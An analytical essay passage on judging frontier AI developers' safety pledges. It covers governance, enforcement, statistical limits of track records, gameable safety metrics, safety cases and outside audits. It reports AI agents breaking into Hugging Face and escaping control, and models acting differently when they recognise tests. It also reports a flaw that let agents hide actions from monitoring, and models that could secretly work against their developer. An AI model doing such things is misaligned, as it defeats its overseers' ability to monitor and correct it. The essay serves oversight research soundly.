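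The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also weaker than its power to elect a majority of the board suggests. It elects three of the seven directors directly and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie. But a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that fourth director's appointment or removal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trust can't make everyday decisions for the directors and might be unable to remove a majority of them.

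Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI because its draft prospectus is confidential. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. The most useful passages will be any that describe the Preparedness Framework, the promise to halt development of a Critical model, or the company's freedom to change either.

### A promise nobody can enforce

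On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A careless developer could sign it and give up almost nothing, so the signatures are weak evidence of which of the six companies will behave well.

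A developer could still face legal penalties for lying about the accord. If it falsely told the public that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and a listed company might also mislead its shareholders. The accord will therefore be more useful as evidence if the signatories publish specific claims about what they have done to honour it.

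The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation is not a finding that any of them misled anyone. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have been the original reason for it.

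The FTC has punished a large technology company over its promises before. In 2011 it accused Google of deceiving consumers about privacy, and a year later it brought a second privacy case, which Google settled for $22.5 million, a record at the time, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it. An order requiring a developer to describe its safeguards accurately would make the developer's later statements more credible, even if the first case ended without a fine.

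### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could override much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would pre-empt significant parts of state law. Calvin objects that some of the wording seems designed to stop states from blocking dangerous models. He accepts that the draft has good provisions, but thinks the federal government would have to meet an enormously high standard to block a developer's work.

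thezvi considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. Because it would displace so much state law, he isn't convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. In November he proposed federal legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole industry.

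A federal law that replaced state law would make developers' statements much more believable if it kept California's duty to follow a published framework, its ban on misleading statements and its protection for employees, but raised the maximum fine from $1 million to a share of revenue. It would make them less believable if it replaced those duties with only general principles. Anthropic could help settle the dispute by publishing its draft beside SB 53 and explaining what would replace each state duty the bill would displace, and who could enforce the replacement.

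## What would count as credible evidence that a change is beneficial

The law can punish a developer for lying about a revised pledge, but a developer can also be honestly mistaken about the revision's effects. Suppose a developer drops its rule that outside testers get two weeks with each model before launch. It promises instead to monitor how people use the model after launch and fix problems quickly, and it says this will make people safer. An outsider could assess that claim, or a similar claim about any other revision, by asking six questions.

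1. Does the change favour the developer's profit? This one does, because each model goes on sale two weeks sooner. That is no argument against the change, but it makes the announcement weak evidence.

2. Did the developer make a measurable prediction, with a date, before the change took effect? "Our safeguards will improve" is too vague to fail. "By June 30 we will fix new jailbreaks in two days on average, down from ten" could fail. The developer should also predict whatever the change might make worse. Here, that is the number of dangerous flaws that reach the public, which could rise even if the developer fixes each one faster.

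3. What would the old policy have required in the same situation? Outsiders can apply both rules to recent models. If testers found a serious flaw before launch in two of the last five models, the new rule would have let both flaws reach customers. This question also catches a developer that presents something its old policy already required as a new safeguard.

4. Has someone whom the developer neither pays nor can silence seen the data? A developer can silence an unpaid evaluator by cutting off its access, deleting its evidence or punishing employees who talk to it.

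5. Would failure reverse the change? The developer could promise to restore the two-week rule on July 1 if it misses its target. A developer that doubted its own claim would be reluctant to promise this, because it would expect to lose the earlier launches. If the change made the rules stricter, failure should lead to something stronger still, not a return to the old rule.

6. Has the developer accepted the same reasoning when it was costly? This developer argues that real use reveals more flaws than testing does. If it believes that, it should also monitor its own staff's use of unreleased models, which brings in no revenue. If it applies the argument only where this speeds up a launch, the argument is probably not its real reason.

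A good change can fail several of these tests, for instance if a sudden danger left no time to make a prediction, so the answers shouldn't be added up into a score. When a change fails several tests, the outsider has learned little from the developer and has to judge the change by what it does.

### Why a clean record proves little

The obvious alternative is to wait and see whether anything goes wrong. But if a safeguard fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. An outsider can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

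p ≈ 3/n

A safeguard that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, it would let through 10,000 of every million dangerous requests.

Track records provide much weaker evidence about catastrophes. If six developers each operated for ten years without causing one, outsiders would have 60 developer-years of evidence. They could conclude only that the average risk was below about 5% per developer per year, a limit far too high to be reassuring.

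The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A team that tries ten attacks in 30 wordings each has run 300 trials. But if the wordings of each attack tend to succeed or fail together, the team has effectively tested only ten cases, and ten cases with no successful attack are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

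Showing that a change is an improvement takes even more data. Suppose a new policy halves a safeguard's failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Researchers would need nearly 50,000 trials under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a catastrophe wouldn't settle whether a policy change was beneficial. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new policy cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and a 50% chance that it left the risk at 1%. If a catastrophe happens the following year, the outsider should still think there is about a 33% chance that the policy reduced the risk.

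### What to measure instead

Outsiders can measure things that happen more often than catastrophes, though a developer can game each of these measures.

The quickest evidence to gather comes from independent tests of how long a skilled team needs to get past the safeguards. A developer could skew the results by preparing its filters for the attacks it expects, giving testers a better-protected version than customers get, or allowing them too little time. Testers can make this harder by keeping some attacks secret and using ordinary customer accounts.

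Another weakness of testing a model's own behaviour is that the model may recognise the test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test measures heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised its researchers, who might have expected models to behave better when they recognised a test. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each will misbehave.

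Incident counts are evidence from real use, but they mean little unless outsiders know how much use there was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". The first figure counts organisations and the second counts incidents, and neither is a rate. If a developer had 20 incidents in 10 million hours of use one year and 30 incidents in 30 million hours the next, its incident rate would halve even though the number of incidents rose.

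A developer can lower its reported incident rate by defining incidents narrowly, searching for them less carefully, or adding millions of hours of harmless chat to the total. An honest developer that improves its monitoring may look worse because it finds more incidents. Rates based on only a few incidents are also imprecise. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about two per 100,000. Even if the runs were independent and the company missed nothing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

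Comparisons are even harder when people change what they use a model for. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by giving different models the same real conversations, with identifying details removed, and comparing how each model continues them. For tasks that involve tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal to the model being tested that the situation is artificial.

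A third measure is the delay between a model gaining a dangerous ability and the developer having a working safeguard. A developer can game this measure most easily by noticing the ability late. For example, if a model gains the ability on March 1 but the developer doesn't recognise it until June 1, a safeguard that works from June 8 can be reported as a delay of seven days. The true delay is 99 days. When OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools, but outsiders don't know when Astra first had the ability. Evaluators could find out by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training.

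Outside reviewers can also count the capability thresholds they think a model has crossed without the developer declaring it. OpenAI itself declared Astra Critical, and Anthropic promises to discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, so reviewers have a stated position to compare with their own. A developer could reduce the count by rewriting a threshold, choosing lenient reviewers, or giving them too little access to reach a conclusion. Reviewers should therefore judge the model against both the old and new wording, and report separately how often they couldn't tell.

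Using several measures together helps, because gaming one can make another look worse. For example, a developer that recognises dangerous abilities late will report shorter delays, but reviewers will find more thresholds that it hasn't declared.

### Comparing developers

As with Responsible Care, a measure can improve for reasons other than the new policy. Suppose testers need 40 hours to get past a developer's safeguards before it changes its policy, and 80 hours a year later. If the time also doubled at developers that kept their policies, from 30 hours to 60, the change probably made little difference.

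King and Lenox had data on thousands of chemical facilities, but there are only about half a dozen frontier developers. If one of six developers changes its policy, it has a one in six chance of improving the most even if the change has no effect. If three of the six change their policies, there are 20 ways to choose those three. So even if all three improved more than all the others, that result would happen by chance 5% of the time, which only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

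A developer may also change its policy because it expects its next model to be more dangerous, so comparing developers would mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the model. Developers also copy each other. If Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment leads competitors to weaken their own pledges, safety may decline at all of them, and comparing them would make Anthropic's change look harmless.

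A developer could get better evidence by testing some changes internally. It could apply a new monitoring system to a random half of its projects for a month, then have a separate team search all the projects for violations in the same way. With hundreds of projects, comparing the two halves could be informative. A pause commitment can't be tested this way because it applies to the whole company.

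### Safety cases and audits

Engineers in other dangerous industries also have to argue that a system is safe before it has a long record. They often do so in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe in a chat window doesn't show that it is safe with access to a company's servers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

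A developer could write a similar case for a policy change. In the earlier example, it would have to support three claims: that monitoring catches the flaws that outside testers used to find, that staff fix those flaws before they cause serious harm, and that launching sooner doesn't expose people to more danger. Writing the claims down makes gaps easier to find. For example, if a flaw helps someone make a pathogen, fixing it two days later may be too late, so the case could fail for biological weapons even if it holds for lesser dangers.

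A case for a policy change must show that the risk is lower than it would have been under the old policy, whereas a safety case for a model must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore prove that a revision helped and still be running an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

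Outside evaluators are now testing parts of such an argument. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will place six people inside the company for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relates, Apollo will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
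- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim is a backup in case the others are wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a model would work against OpenAI and a 20% chance that the monitoring would miss it, the chance of both is 2%, provided that the two are independent. But a model that can hide its intentions during tests may also be able to hide them from the monitoring. In the worst case, the monitoring would miss every such model, and the chance would be 10%. Reviewers should therefore check whether the same weakness could defeat several safeguards at once. (These figures are invented.)

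Of the other three organisations, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. According to ITPro, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. An audit meant mainly to help a developer's engineers can make a model safer, but outsiders should check how much of it they will see.

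Auditors have no common standard yet for how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, but the company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, probably under government regulation. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risk decisions, but under the 2025 framework the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

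Until such a standard exists, outsiders can reasonably ask for more proof when a change would be hard to undo. For example, a developer that drops a two-week test can restore it at the next launch, but it can't recall a model's weights once a thief has posted them online.

### Applying the questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The table applies the six questions to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and to the stricter rules OpenAI adopted after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each question is worded as a test, so that "met" always makes the developer's claim more credible.

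| Test | Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | OpenAI's tightening |
|---|---|---|
| The change costs the developer money overall | Unmet | Partly met |
| The developer made a measurable prediction with a date | Partly met | Partly met |
| The new rules are at least as strict in the same situation | Unmet | Partly met |
| Someone the developer neither pays nor can silence has seen the data | Partly met | Partly met |
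| Failure would reverse the change, or strengthen it if it was a tightening | Unmet | Unknown |
| The developer has accepted the same reasoning when it was costly | Partly met | Met |

A change that tightens a pledge passes the tests on cost and strictness more easily than one that loosens it, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI is the more trustworthy company. A stricter rule can also do harm, for example by taking staff away from more useful safety work.

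Risk Reports and outside reviews are a burden on Anthropic, but surely a much smaller one than the long pause that version 2.2 could have required. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets specific goals, but they measure how much work the company has done, not whether dropping the pause commitment lowered risk. Anthropic could have predicted, for instance, that within a year outside evaluators would disagree less often with its judgements of what its models can do.

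If Anthropic and its competitors all approached a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required it to stop unless the escape clause applied, while version 3.0 lets it continue. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require a pause, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

METR takes no payment and has seen unredacted reports, but Anthropic can delete some of its evidence. No outsider appears to have checked whether the pressure Karnofsky described made Anthropic's judgements before February 2026 too favourable.

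Version 3.0 does not restore the pause commitment if risk rises or Anthropic misses its goals. The situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen, so the company could have made the change temporary, or delayed it until outside reviewers agreed that a pause would let careless competitors take the lead.

Anthropic reasoned that the total risk from all developers matters more than its own share. That reasoning works against Anthropic's commercial interests when it supports rules that bind Anthropic too, and Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block model releases. But Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to match a competitor's better safeguard, even one that costs about the same.

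OpenAI's tightening was expensive, but another break-in could have been too, so the overall cost is unclear. OpenAI stated a measurable aim, to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, but didn't predict how much incidents would fall or by when. In the September escape, the monitoring met the 30-minute target, but staff took much longer to stop the model.

The 2025 framework already required safeguards while OpenAI was developing a Critical model, so some of the stricter rules were not new promises. Other rules went beyond the framework. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. But it also let some work on Astra continue when, on one reading of the framework, it should have halted all work on the model.

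In a trial review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how any deletions affect its conclusions, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that these arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

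Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had linked his dismissal to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on confidential information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which relays reporting by the Associated Press. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but METR would learn less from employees who thought talking to it could get them fired.

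When the new safeguards failed in September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That was a sensible response, but OpenAI has not published the rewritten framework, so outsiders don't know whether another failure would oblige it to halt again.

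OpenAI has argued that safeguards must stay ahead of what models can do, and it has more than once acted on this reasoning to its own disadvantage, as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies don't lose business. A rule that binds everyone would disadvantage OpenAI less than acting alone. But Fortune reported that, under the 2025 framework's clause on competitors, OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. If a competitor does release such a model, that will be a harder test of whether OpenAI sticks to its reasoning.
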